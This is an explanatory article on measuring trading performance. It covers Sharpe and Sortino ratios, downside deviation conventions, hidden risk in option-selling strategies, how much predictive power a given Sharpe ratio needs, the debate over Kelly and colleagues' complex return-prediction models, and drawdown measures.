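$$\text{Sharpe}_{\text{year}} = \sqrt{N} \times \text{Sharpe}_{\text{period}}$$

For daily returns, $N$ is about 252 trading days and the multiplier is 15.9. Shorter periods have much larger multipliers. *Overreaction as an indicator for momentum in algorithmic trading* (2026) uses returns over 5, 10 and 15 minutes. With 78 five-minute intervals a day, the multiplier is $\sqrt{252 \times 78} \approx 140$, so a five-minute Sharpe ratio of 0.01 annualizes to 1.4.

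The square-root rule goes wrong when one period's return helps to predict the next. In an example from Goetzmann and colleagues, a portfolio repeatedly returns 100%, −40%, 200% and −40%. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.54 per period, so the rule gives 0.77 over two periods. But each pair of periods returns either 20% or 80%, which averages 50% with a standard deviation of 30%, so the true ratio is 1.67. By contrast, annualising often exaggerates the Sharpe ratios of hedge funds, because funds may value rarely traded assets at old prices. This spreads a gain or loss over several months and makes the monthly returns look smoother than they should.

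These are the risk-adjusted results for the ten-day example, before trading costs and with an interest rate of zero. The standard deviations use a divisor of nine instead of ten, as is usual for a sample.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily return | −0.05% | +0.49% | +0.18% |
| Standard deviation | 1.05% | 0.92% | 0.15% |
| Daily Sharpe ratio | −0.05 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| Annualised Sharpe ratio | −0.8 | 8.5 | 19.4 |

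B's Sharpe ratio of 8.5 and C's of 19.4 are implausibly high. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the firms in each industry will do better over the coming year, buys that half and shorts the other. On American share prices from 1981 to 1999, this analyst never had a losing year but had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26 when spreading money equally across industries. B's ratio is twice that, even though B is wrong about the direction half the time. The ratios are this high because ten days is far too short a test, so short that B's average return is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

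### Downside deviation and the Sortino ratio

The standard deviation treats an unusually large gain as risk, just like an unusually large loss. The Sortino ratio counts only returns below a target $\tau$ as risk. Kidd (2012), in *The Sortino Ratio*, explains that it takes its name from Frank Sortino of the Pension Research Institute, and that the target is the lowest return the investor is willing to accept. The calculation has four steps:

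1. Subtract the target from each return, and replace any positive result with zero.
2. Square the results.
3. Average the squares over all periods, including those with a zero.
4. Take the square root. This is the downside deviation.

The Sortino ratio is the average return above the target divided by the downside deviation:

$$DD_\tau = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(r_t-\tau,\,0)^2}, \qquad \text{Sortino} = \frac{\bar{r}-\tau}{DD_\tau}$$

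With a target of zero, B's shortfalls are its five losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points. Their squares add up to 0.27, the average over ten days is 0.027, and the square root gives a downside deviation of 0.164. Dividing 0.49 by 0.164 gives a Sortino ratio of 2.98. A's ratio is −0.06. C has no losing day, so its downside deviation is zero and its Sortino ratio is undefined.

The Sortino ratio depends heavily on the target. An example from the hedge fund Red Rock Capital, published on the managed futures website IASG, uses eight annual returns of 17%, 15%, 23%, −5%, 12%, 9%, 13% and −4%. With a target of zero, the average is 10%, the downside deviation is 2.26% and the Sortino ratio is 4.4. For a pension fund that needs 8% a year, the average is only 2 percentage points above the target, the downside deviation is 6.3% and the ratio is 0.32. The target can also change the ranking. If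 the target in the ten-day example is 0.1% a day, the three days when C earned nothing count as shortfalls, and C's Sortino ratio is 1.46, below B's 1.68.

### Averaging over the losing days only

A common mistake in calculating downside deviation is to divide the sum of squared shortfalls by the number of losing periods instead of the number of all periods. For B, dividing 0.27 by 5 instead of 10 raises the downside deviation to 0.232 and lowers the Sortino ratio from 2.98 to 2.11. Red Rock Capital's example shows why this is wrong. One strategy has shortfalls of 0, 0, 0 and −10, while another has −10 every time. Averaging over only the losing periods gives both a downside deviation of 10, even though one loses four times as often, whereas averaging over all periods gives the correct figures of 5 and 10.

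Software and published figures don't all follow the same convention. The R package *PerformanceAnalytics* allows either divisor, according to its RDocumentation page. Northern Trust's *Statistics Formulas* instead defines downside risk as the annualised standard deviation of the negative returns. This measures how much the losses differ from one another, so a strategy that lost exactly 10% every month would have no downside risk. B's losses are similar in size, so this method would raise its Sortino ratio to 5.86.

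One argument for dividing by the number of losing periods is that dividing by all periods gives a figure that isn't directly comparable with the standard deviation, as Chambers and Lu (2017) point out in *Semivolatility of Returns as a Measure of Downside Risk*. Cesarone, Corradini and Giunta (2026) show in *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* that, for symmetric returns, the downside deviation below the average is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2}$. An ordinary strategy with a small average return should therefore have a Sortino ratio about 1.4 times its Sharpe ratio, so a difference of that size isn't a sign of unusually low downside risk.

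The downside deviation is also harder to annualise than the standard deviation. Kidd quotes Amelia Hopkins, an investment manager, who calculated the downside deviation of the S&P 500 for 2001–2010 with a target of 5% a year. Monthly returns gave 3.71%, or about 12.8% after multiplying by $\sqrt{12}$. Only four of the ten yearly returns were below 5%, and Hopkins found that using yearly returns gave a dramatically different number. The square-root rule works for the standard deviation because the standard deviation measures spread around the average. A shortfall also depends on how far the average is above the target, and that distance grows in proportion to time. Over longer periods, a strategy whose average return is above the target therefore falls short less often than the square-root rule implies.

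### Rare large gains

Suppose a strategy earns 0.1% on eight days, loses 0.2% on one and gains 5% on another. A second strategy has the same returns, except that it gains only 0.5% on its best day instead of 5%.

| Best day | Average daily return | Sharpe ratio | Sortino ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | 0.56% | 0.36 | 8.9 |
| +0.5% | 0.11% | 0.66 | 1.7 |

The strategy with the 5% day never does worse than the other and earns five times as much, yet its Sharpe ratio is little more than half as high. The same effect lowered the all-knowing analyst's Sharpe ratio, because the gains were always positive but varied a lot from year to year. Goetzmann and colleagues conclude that a manager can usually raise the Sharpe ratio by giving up the highest returns.

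The Sortino ratio handles this case correctly, but a lucky day can easily inflate it. Kidd warns that exceptionally large gains may come from a single event, and that the same strategy could produce losses of a similar size in the future. If the strategy won a 5% bet on a coin toss, the Sortino ratio would count the gain in full but not the 5% it might have lost.

### Small steady gains and a crash

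The seller of a put option receives a fee, the premium, and must compensate the buyer if an asset's price falls below an agreed level. If that level is far below today's price, the seller collects premiums month after month and looks very skilful until the market crashes.

Suppose such a strategy earns 0.8% and 1.2% in alternate months for five years. Its annualised Sharpe ratio is about 17, and its Sortino ratio is undefined because it has never lost money. If it then loses 40% in a single month, both ratios become about 0.2. The strategy was just as risky during the first five years, but the ratios were calculated from returns that did not yet include a loss.

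The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that had boasted in 1998 of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry", according to Goetzmann and colleagues. The fund had apparently sold put options on American share indices. Its manager reportedly guaranteed profits of 1–2% a month in flat or rising markets, and said the fund could lose money only if the stocks behind the options dropped by more than 30%. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, argued that standard risk tools miss many of the risks such funds take. He described an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that would have earned 41% a year from 1992 to 1999 with no losing years, according to Econbrowser, an economics blog. The S&P 500 returned 16% a year over the same period.

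Goetzmann and colleagues worked out which strategy has the highest possible Sharpe ratio for someone with no forecasting skill who can trade options. It sells put options and also call options, which require the seller to pay out if the price rises above a certain level. The seller earns a regular income but gives up the largest gains and risks rare, very large losses. Other researchers had found that real option sellers also have high Sharpe ratios. *Option Strategies* cites a study by Coval and Shumway in which selling a put and a call together on the S&P 500 earned 3.15% a week with a standard deviation of 19%, an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.19 and more than double the stock market's. Researchers have since designed measures that are harder to manipulate.

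Even without options, a period with few losses can hide risk. Kidd retells an example from Sortino and Forsey about Japanese shares, which rose every year from 1980 to 1989 and then fell 39% in 1990. With yearly returns and a target of zero, the Sortino ratio for the 1980s would be undefined, like C's. The monthly returns include 36 losses, the largest 12%, and give a downside deviation of 2.74% a month. Fitting a smooth curve to the monthly returns raised this to 3.20%. Sortino and Forsey also built thousands of imaginary years by drawing months at random from the 1980s, and found a remote chance of losing 42.7% in one year. This method can only recombine losses that have already happened, so it would find no risk in the option seller's first five years.

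### Negative average returns

When the average excess return is negative, a higher standard deviation improves the Sharpe ratio by bringing it closer to zero. Forecaster A loses 0.05% a day with a standard deviation of 1.05% and has a daily Sharpe ratio of −0.05. Another forecaster who lost the same 0.05% a day with a standard deviation of 0.5% would have a ratio of −0.10 and rank below A. The Sortino ratio has the same flaw.

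Sharpe argues in *Morningstar's Performance Measures* that this is "not a paradox". Someone who had decided in advance on a standard deviation of 0.5% would have held about half a unit with A and lost only about 0.024% a day, so A would have been the better choice. Morningstar, the fund-rating company, accepts that the result is consistent with portfolio theory but says many retail investors find it counterintuitive. Kidd calls negative Sharpe ratios uninformative. Sharpe's defence applies only to someone who would take a fixed amount of risk regardless. Someone choosing between forecasters can also choose not to trade, which beats both forecasters here. For them, a negative ratio means that the strategy earned less than safe assets, and its exact size is no use for ranking.

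### When the Sortino ratio changes the ranking

The Sortino ratio can rank strategies differently from the Sharpe ratio only if the strategies' return distributions have different shapes. Schuhmacher and Eling (2012), in *A decision-theoretic foundation for reward-to-risk performance measures*, proved that if the distributions differ only in their average and spread, then under mild conditions a family of downside measures, including ratios of the Sortino type, gives the same ranking as the Sharpe ratio.

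For ordinary funds, measures of downside risk seem to add little to the average and standard deviation of returns. In a sample of diversified American stock funds from 1994 to 1996, Sharpe found that these two statistics explained 98% of the differences in funds' average monthly loss, a simpler measure of downside risk. Cesarone and colleagues compared 17 portfolio strategies without short selling, using 18.6 years of data on Dow Jones companies and 14.1 years on Nasdaq-100 companies. Building portfolios with downside deviation instead of the standard deviation made no significant difference to the Sharpe ratio.

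In such cases, any disagreement between the two ratios is mostly noise. Downside deviation ignores the size of every return above the target, so it uses less of the data. For normally distributed returns with a target near the average, its typical percentage error is about 1.6 times that of the standard deviation.

The Sortino ratio is more useful for comparing strategies whose returns are skewed in different ways, such as one that sells options and one that makes many small losing bets in the hope of a big win. Even then, the track record needs to include enough bad periods to measure the losses. B's ten-day record shows how a short one can mislead. If B's returns were normally distributed, its daily Sharpe ratio of 0.53 would correspond to a Sortino ratio of about 1.2. Its Sortino ratio is 2.98 because its big moves were all gains, but there were only three of them, and it lost 0.4% in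 total over the other seven days.

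## How much predictive power a Sharpe ratio needs

A forecaster can explain almost none of the movement in prices and still earn a good Sharpe ratio. Two formulas give the predictive power needed, one for a trader who times a single asset and one for a trader who makes many separate bets. Both assume that the trader knows how good the forecasts are and sizes positions to match. Real forecasts contain estimation error, which can push R² below zero even when trading on them makes money.

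### Timing one asset

Campbell and Thompson, who tested dividend yields and interest rates against the historical average return, also worked out what a given R² is worth to an investor. Suppose an asset's excess return next period is

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $x_t$ is the part that the forecaster can predict and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part that nobody can. The predictable part averages zero and has variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the unpredictable part has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The squared Sharpe ratio from buying and holding, and the R² with the average return as the benchmark, are

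$$S^2 = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

An investor with the forecast expects a return of $\mu + x_t$ this period and faces a remaining risk of $\sigma_\varepsilon$. The squared Sharpe ratio on offer is therefore $(\mu+x_t)^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which is high in some periods and near zero in others. Its average is $(\mu^2+\sigma_x^2)/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Dividing the top and bottom by the total variance gives the Campbell–Thompson relation:

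$$S_{\text{forecast}}^2 = \frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

To get this ratio, the investor has to hold more of the asset when its expected return is higher. The Sharpe ratio of the whole track record is slightly lower because the positions vary in size, but the difference is negligible when R² is a few percent or less.

Every term is per period, so a yearly Sharpe ratio must be converted first. A buy-and-hold ratio of 0.37 a year is 0.107 a month, or 0.0114 when squared. With a monthly R² of 0.5%, the relation gives 0.0164 / 0.995 = 0.0165, whose square root is 0.128 a month, or about 0.44 a year. The Sharpe ratio rises by a fifth, but average profit rises by about 45% for an investor with the same risk aversion, because the higher ratio also justifies a larger position.

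This table gives the yearly Sharpe ratio for other values of R².

| R² per period | Monthly forecasts, buy-and-hold Sharpe 0.37 | Monthly forecasts, asset with no average return | Daily forecasts, asset with no average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 0.44 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| 2% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 2.27 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 3.64 |

An R² of 1% gives a much higher annual Sharpe ratio on daily returns than on monthly ones, because the trader can use the forecast 252 times a year instead of 12. By Zhang's formula, a trader who calls the daily direction of the S&P 500 correctly 55% of the time has an R² of about 0.55%, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2. A daily R² of 5% would be extraordinary, and a backtest that shows one probably contains a mistake.

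### Making many bets

Grinold and Kahn's fundamental law of active management extends the same idea to a trader who bets on many things at once:

$$\text{information ratio} \approx \text{IC} \times \sqrt{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of independent bets a year, which they call breadth. The formula follows from the Campbell–Thompson relation. For a single bet on an asset whose average return is zero, R² is the square of the IC, so the relation gives a Sharpe ratio of $\text{IC}/\sqrt{1-\text{IC}^2}$. This is almost exactly the IC when the IC is small. Making $N$ independent bets multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{N}$, just as annualising does.

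A forecaster who is right 51% of the time on bets that win or lose the same amount gains 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 per unit staked on average. The standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so the Sharpe ratio is 0.02 per bet. Over $N$ bets a year it is $0.02\sqrt{N}$, so reaching 2 takes 10,000 bets a year, or about 40 every trading day. If price moves are normally distributed and the forecaster is no better at predicting the big ones, Acar's factor of 0.80 reduces the Sharpe ratio per bet, and the number of bets needed rises to about 15,700.

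The law explains how some foundation models, large networks pretrained on many price series, can have a high Sharpe ratio before trading costs even with an R² near zero. It also explains why someone who makes one call a month on the stock market needs a much higher IC than someone who ranks thousands of shares to reach the same Sharpe ratio. For a Sharpe ratio of 1, the monthly caller needs an IC of 0.29.

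The weak point is the word "independent". If the results of any two bets have a correlation of $\rho$, the information ratio becomes

$$\text{IC} \times \sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}}$$

With an IC of 0.05, 100 independent bets have a ratio of 0.5. If the correlation $\rho$ between bets is 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.15, and increasing the number of bets to 1,000 barely changes it, because even an unlimited number of such bets is equivalent to at most ten independent ones. Someone who predicts that 500 shares will all rise tomorrow has made close to one bet on the market. A long-short portfolio cancels the market's move, but if its longs are all banks and its shorts are all oil companies, it is still close to a single bet on banks against oil.

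Splitting a forecast into shorter periods doesn't add breadth either. Suppose a forecast of next month's return has an IC of 0.07. A trader could count it as 21 daily forecasts, but its IC for a single day would be about 0.07/√21, or 0.015. The higher $N$ and lower IC offset each other exactly, so the Sharpe ratio doesn't change.

The law also fails under portfolio constraints, because it assumes that the trader can act fully on every forecast. A fund that isn't allowed to sell short can drop a small company with a bad forecast from its portfolio, but it can't bet against the company any further. Analysts account for this by multiplying the formula by a transfer coefficient, the correlation between the positions the trader wants and those the trader can hold. A coefficient of 0.6 reduces an information ratio of 1 to 0.6, even though the forecasts are the same.

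### A negative R² with a positive Sharpe ratio

Both formulas use the forecasts' true R² or IC. A measured out-of-sample R² is lower, because estimating a model from limited data adds errors unrelated to the asset. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) point out in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that the Campbell–Thompson relation holds only for an analyst who has the right model and far more data than parameters. Other analysts can earn a good Sharpe ratio even with a very poor R².

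They show why by splitting up the MSE. Let the trader hold a position equal to the forecast $f$. Then

$$\text{MSE} = E[r^2] - 2\,E[f r] + E[f^2]$$

and the R² against a forecast of zero is

$$R^2 = \frac{2\,E[f r] - E[f^2]}{E[r^2]}$$

The term $E[fr]$ is the average gross profit, and $E[f^2]$ is the average squared position. The strategy makes money on average whenever $E[fr]$ is positive, but R² is negative whenever the average squared position is more than twice the average profit. Forecasts that vary together with returns can therefore be profitable and still have a negative R² if they vary too much.

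A forecast on the wrong scale is the simplest case. Multiplying every forecast by ten, which lowered R² from +1% to −80% in an earlier example, leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. Random noise in the forecasts does reduce the Sharpe ratio, but much less than it reduces R². In the same example, returns have a standard deviation of 1% and the correctly scaled forecast has one of 0.1%. Suppose a badly estimated model adds noise unrelated to returns.

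| Standard deviation of the noise | R² against zero | Average daily profit | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1% | unchanged | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 0% | unchanged | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | −3% | unchanged | 0.7 |
| 0.5% | −24% | unchanged | 0.3 |

The noise makes the trader's positions sometimes too large and sometimes on the wrong side, but the gains and losses it causes average out to zero, leaving the profit from the real signal. The trader would do better with the same average position and less noise, so a very negative R² indicates a weakness in the model even when the strategy is profitable.

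### 12,000 features and twelve months of data

Kelly and colleagues used this result to argue for very large models. In an ordinary regression, the estimates become more variable as the number of features (input variables) approaches the number of observations. When the two are equal, the regression fits its training data perfectly and its expected R² on new data falls towards minus infinity. Beyond that point, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Choosing the set with the smallest coefficients makes the forecasts less variable again, and adding features allows those coefficients to be smaller still. A ridge penalty on large coefficients shrinks the forecasts further.

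With the right penalty, both R² and the Sharpe ratio provably keep rising as the modeller adds features, provided that many features each contain a little information about returns and no model in use includes all of them. The extra features then reduce approximation error by more than they increase estimation error.

The test used monthly returns on the American stock market from 1926 to 2020 and 15 standard predictors, including dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. To get more features from the same information, Kelly and colleagues multiplied the predictors by random weights, added them up and took the sine and cosine. Repeating this with new random weights gave from 2 to 12,000 features. Each month they fitted the regression to the previous 12 months, forecast the next month's return and took a position equal to the forecast. They repeated this procedure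 with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the results. They also tried training windows of 60 and 120 months.

With 12-month windows, R² was negative for the vast majority of the models, and the Sharpe ratio generally rose with the number of features. The information ratio here excludes the part of the strategy's return that comes from simply being invested in the market.

| Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
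|---|---|---|---|
| 15 predictors, no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 15 predictors, strong penalty | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12,000 features, strong penalty | +0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The second row is the clearest example of a forecaster with a negative R² that a trader could have used profitably. The second and third rows differ by more than four percentage points in R² but have almost the same Sharpe ratio.

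Kelly and colleagues describe the 0.47 in their introduction as the improvement over buying and holding, but in their detailed results they report it as the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. The market's ratio was about 0.51 over nearly the same years, so the strategy alone did slightly worse than holding shares. It would have been valuable in combination with the market, because an information ratio of 0.31 raises the best available Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about $\sqrt{0.51^2+0.31^2} = 0.60$.

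The large model had some attractive features that the Sharpe ratio does not measure. Its worst monthly loss was 1.2 standard deviations, against 2.4 for the 15-predictor model with the same penalty. It rarely bet against the market, and it reduced its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample. Kelly and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to sell before recessions.

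### Nagel's objection

Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, and monthly stock returns are mostly noise, so economists usually think it takes decades of data to link returns to either one. It would be remarkable if the model had found such a link in 12 months of data. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that it did not and that its profits have a simpler explanation.

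When there are more features than observations, the forecast from a regression without a penalty is just a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weight on each past return depends on how similar the predictors were just before it to the predictors today. With thousands of random features, the similarity between today's predictors $x_t$ and those of an earlier month $x_s$ is close to

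$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\lVert x_t - x_s\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that Kelly and colleagues set to 2. Given decades of data, this method would look for past months that resembled today and average the returns that followed them, which is a sensible way to forecast. Given 12 months of slow-moving predictors, the months that most resemble today are nearly always the most recent ones. The forecast is therefore high when recent returns were high, so the strategy buys after the market has gone up. Traders call this momentum. When the predictors are jumping around, no past month looks much like today, and the weights and positions shrink. This happens around recessions, which explains why the strategy got out of the market without any foresight.

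Nagel deliberately built a simple rule that does the same thing. It averages the last 12 monthly returns, with a weight of 12 on the latest and 1 on the oldest, and divides by the average variance of the predictors over the year. After adjustment for market exposure, the simple rule had a higher information ratio than the 12,000-feature model. When Nagel controlled for the simple rule's returns, about two thirds of the large model's extra return disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

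Two experiments then tested whether the large model had learned momentum from the data or would have followed it regardless. In the first, Nagel added an artificial component to the real returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learns from its training data should then stop buying after rises. In the second, Nagel kept the real returns but scrambled the predictors by randomly flipping the sign of each predictor's unexpected change each month. This removes most of the predictors' information about future returns but preserves how slowly they move and when they are volatile.

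| Data | 12,000 features: information ratio (t-statistic) | Simple momentum rule: information ratio (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Real returns and predictors | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Artificial returns that reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) |

The large model kept buying after rises even when artificial reversals in the data made this lose money, and it did nearly as well with scrambled predictors as with real ones. The reversals are too weak for anyone to detect in 12 monthly returns, but so is the momentum in the real data, which is why it's hard to believe that the model discovered that momentum there. The scrambling experiment is slightly less conclusive because, as Nagel acknowledges, the volatility of the predictors survives the scrambling and could contain some real information about returns.

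Nagel also calculated how much a model could learn from so little data. From 12 observations, it can learn about only 12 directions in a space of 12,000 features. Even if returns contained no noise, the monthly Sharpe ratio would be about $\sqrt{12/12{,}000} = 0.03$, or roughly 0.1 a year. With the amount of noise that Kelly and colleagues assume in their theoretical examples, it would be 0.017 a year. The measured figure is around 0.3, so by this calculation most of it must come from something other than what the model learned from the data.

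### The reply and the work since

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied to Nagel and several other critics that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory and findings. They ran their own scrambling test with artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones, and the strategy lost its performance. Nagel responds that these artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing as well as the information. Both results follow from Nagel's account, but Kelly and Malamud's test does show that the strategy needs more from its predictors than slow movement.

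They also objected that the simple momentum rule is an unfair benchmark because Nagel designed it after seeing which strategy had worked. This is a reasonable objection to crediting the rule with skill, but a weaker one to the two experiments, which don't depend on the rule being an established strategy.

Other critics questioned how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. Jonathan Berk noted that a trader could not have earned the published Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 sets of random weights. Daniel Buncic found that larger models no longer did better once he added an intercept (a constant term in the regression) and averaged the forecasts across the random sets before calculating performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models in effect produces a large one. Papers by Cartea, Jin and Shi and by Fallahgoul concluded that errors in the predictors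 and small samples limit what complex models can learn.

The missing intercept is central to the most detailed follow-up. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, put it back and proved that if the features contain no information, the best possible penalty is infinite. The model then ignores its features and forecasts the average return over the training window. When they let each month's data choose the penalty, it came out at the maximum allowed in 48% of months. This is how the large model compared with a strategy whose position is just the average return of the past 12 months:

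| Sharpe ratio | Buy and hold | Past 12-month average | 12,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

With the 12-month average as the benchmark, the model's R² was zero to two decimal places in all three periods. Over the full period, its returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the average strategy, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant. Guo and colleagues also matched the returns with blocks of predictors from randomly chosen other dates. Two thirds of these deliberately useless predictors gave a higher Sharpe ratio than the real ones. The complaint about Nagel's rule does not apply to their benchmark, because researchers had used the historical average for decades. In one more favourable result, the large model added something significant to the average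 strategy over the full period with 120-month windows and a weak penalty, but this disappeared when the penalty was chosen from the data.

Both Nagel and Guo and colleagues reproduced the profit, so the dispute is over what explains it. A position that follows recent returns makes money in a market with momentum, whatever model produced it. Those profits would stop when the momentum did, and Nagel's chart shows that nearly all the gains came before the 1970s. A Sharpe ratio of 0.47 with a t-statistic of 4.5 is fairly reliable evidence that the strategy would have made money over those 90 years. Showing that the forecaster found something in the predictors also requires checking that a trader could not have got the same positions without them.

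A low R² doesn't settle the question in the other direction. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derived a lower bound on the R² of someone who knew the true relationship between the predictors and returns:

$$R^2_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{R^2_{OOS} + L}{1+L}$$

The term $L$ measures how much noise a model of a given size picks up from a training sample of a given length, and one can calculate it from the predictors alone. For American market returns, the out-of-sample R² was negative but the estimated true R² was at least 20%, compared with the 1–2% that the best machine-learning models achieve on monthly data. The Campbell–Thompson relation would turn a monthly R² of 20% into a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.8, or about 1.5 after allowing for the uneven positions. That is around three times the Sharpe ratio of buying and holding, so either the estimate is a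 striking discovery or the assumptions behind the bound don't hold for these data. Even if the estimate is right, a trader can't use this predictability without a model that is able to learn it.

Large models have a better chance when they compare many shares instead of timing one market, because each month then supplies thousands of observations. Nagel accepts that the mechanical momentum explanation is much weaker when models compare shares, particularly with decades of training data. Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, used 180-month windows and up to 432 million candidate factors, each a portfolio built from company characteristics. A portfolio that used at most 180 of the factors had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3.59, against 3.53 for one that used them all. With fewer candidates, the portfolio that used them all had the higher ratio.

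## Drawdown: losses from a peak

The Sharpe and Sortino ratios are the same whatever order the returns arrive in. The order matters to the person holding the account, because five losses in a row take it much further down than five losses scattered among gains. Drawdown measures this. It is the amount by which an account has fallen below its highest earlier value. If $V_t$ is the account's value and $M_t$ is the highest value so far, counting the starting value, then

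$$D_t = \frac{M_t - V_t}{M_t}$$

An account that rises from $100 to $120 and then falls to $90 has a drawdown of 25%, although it has lost only 10% of the original money.

Maximum drawdown is the largest $D_t$ in the record. Average drawdown is the mean of $D_t$ over all periods, with a zero for each period that ends at a new peak. Time under water is how long the account stays below an earlier peak. A computer can work out all of these in one pass through the returns:

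1. Set the peak to the starting value. Set the worst drawdown, the running sum, the counter and the longest spell to zero.
2. Update the account's value with the next return.
3. If the value is at or above the peak, make it the new peak and reset the counter. Otherwise add one to the counter, and update the longest spell if the counter now exceeds it.
4. Calculate the drawdown, add it to the sum, and update the worst drawdown if this one is larger.
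5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the returns run out, then divide the sum by the number of periods.

The traders in the ten-day example stake the same amount every day, so their drawdowns are in points of summed return and step 4 doesn't divide by the peak. A's running total reaches 0.5 on day 2 and drops to −1.5 on day 3, a drawdown of 2.0 points.

| Before costs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum drawdown (points) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
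| Average drawdown (points) | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Days under water | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Longest spell under water | 4 days, unfinished | 2 days | none |

The starting value has to count as a peak. B loses money on the first two days, so a program that took the end of day 1 as its first peak would report a maximum drawdown of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

### The order of returns

Shuffling B's ten days leaves its average return, standard deviation and daily Sharpe ratio of 0.53 unchanged, but its maximum drawdown could range from 0.3 points, if a gain followed every loss, to 1.1 points, if all five losses came in a row. For A, the range is 2.0 to 3.8 points.

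If each day's return is independent of the others, the same returns were equally likely to come in any order, and the order that occurred was luck. The drawdown then adds little to what the average and the volatility already show. Burkhardt, Duncan and Liu (2013), in *Understanding Drawdowns*, simulated the records of commodity trading advisers, who manage futures accounts for clients. Only the length of the record, the average return and the volatility had much effect on maximum drawdown.

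The order of returns contains information when losses tend to follow losses. Goldberg and Mahmoud (2014), in *Drawdown*, fitted a model to American shares and bonds in which each return depends partly on the one before. The strength of that dependence correlated much more closely with their drawdown measure than with volatility. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, simulated strategies with the same average daily return and volatility but different degrees of long-lasting persistence. Fairly mild persistence doubled the maximum drawdown that one in ten three-year records exceeds. Nearly all of the increase came from gains and losses building up faster than the square-root rule for annualising volatility assumes.

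Landolfi also found that the shape of the returns matters, while Burkhardt and colleagues did not. One of Landolfi's simulated strategies behaves like the option seller described earlier, with bursts of volatility added. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 over three years, its median maximum drawdown was 1.05 times its annual volatility, slightly smaller than the 1.16 times for normally distributed returns. But one record in ten had a maximum drawdown above 2.48 times annual volatility, compared with 1.88 times for normally distributed returns. The two results are compatible, because Burkhardt and colleagues tried much milder skewness and did not simulate bursts of volatility.

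### Why a deep drawdown can end a strategy

After a drawdown of $d$, the account must gain $d/(1-d)$ to get back to its peak, which is a larger percentage than it lost. The required gain is 11% after a 10% loss, 25% after a 20% loss and 100% after a 50% loss. At 8% a year, recovery takes about three years after a 20% loss and nine years after a 50% loss.

A trader who has borrowed money may have to sell before prices recover. Suppose a trader puts up $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares, and the shares fall 20% overnight. The position is now worth $240, of which $40 is the trader's own. If the broker requires the trader to own at least a quarter of the position, it will make a margin call, a demand for more money. A trader who can't pay must sell. If the shares then return to their old price, a trader who kept them has the original $100 back, while one who had to sell them all still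 has $40. Goldberg and Mahmoud describe forced sales of this kind as commonplace in the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

Investors can also withdraw their money after a large drawdown. *Maximum Drawdown as Predictor of Mutual Fund Performance and Flows* (Yan and Riley, 2022) found that mutual funds with larger maximum drawdowns attracted less money, even after controlling for the usual measures of past performance. According to *Drawdown Derivatives to a Hitting Time* (Atteson and Carr, 2022), some hedge funds shut down any portfolio manager who hits a drawdown limit, but have no equivalent rule for missing out on gains. Slides from IAQF, a professional association for quantitative finance, suggest a warning at a 15% drawdown, a shutdown at 20% and at most a year to recover.

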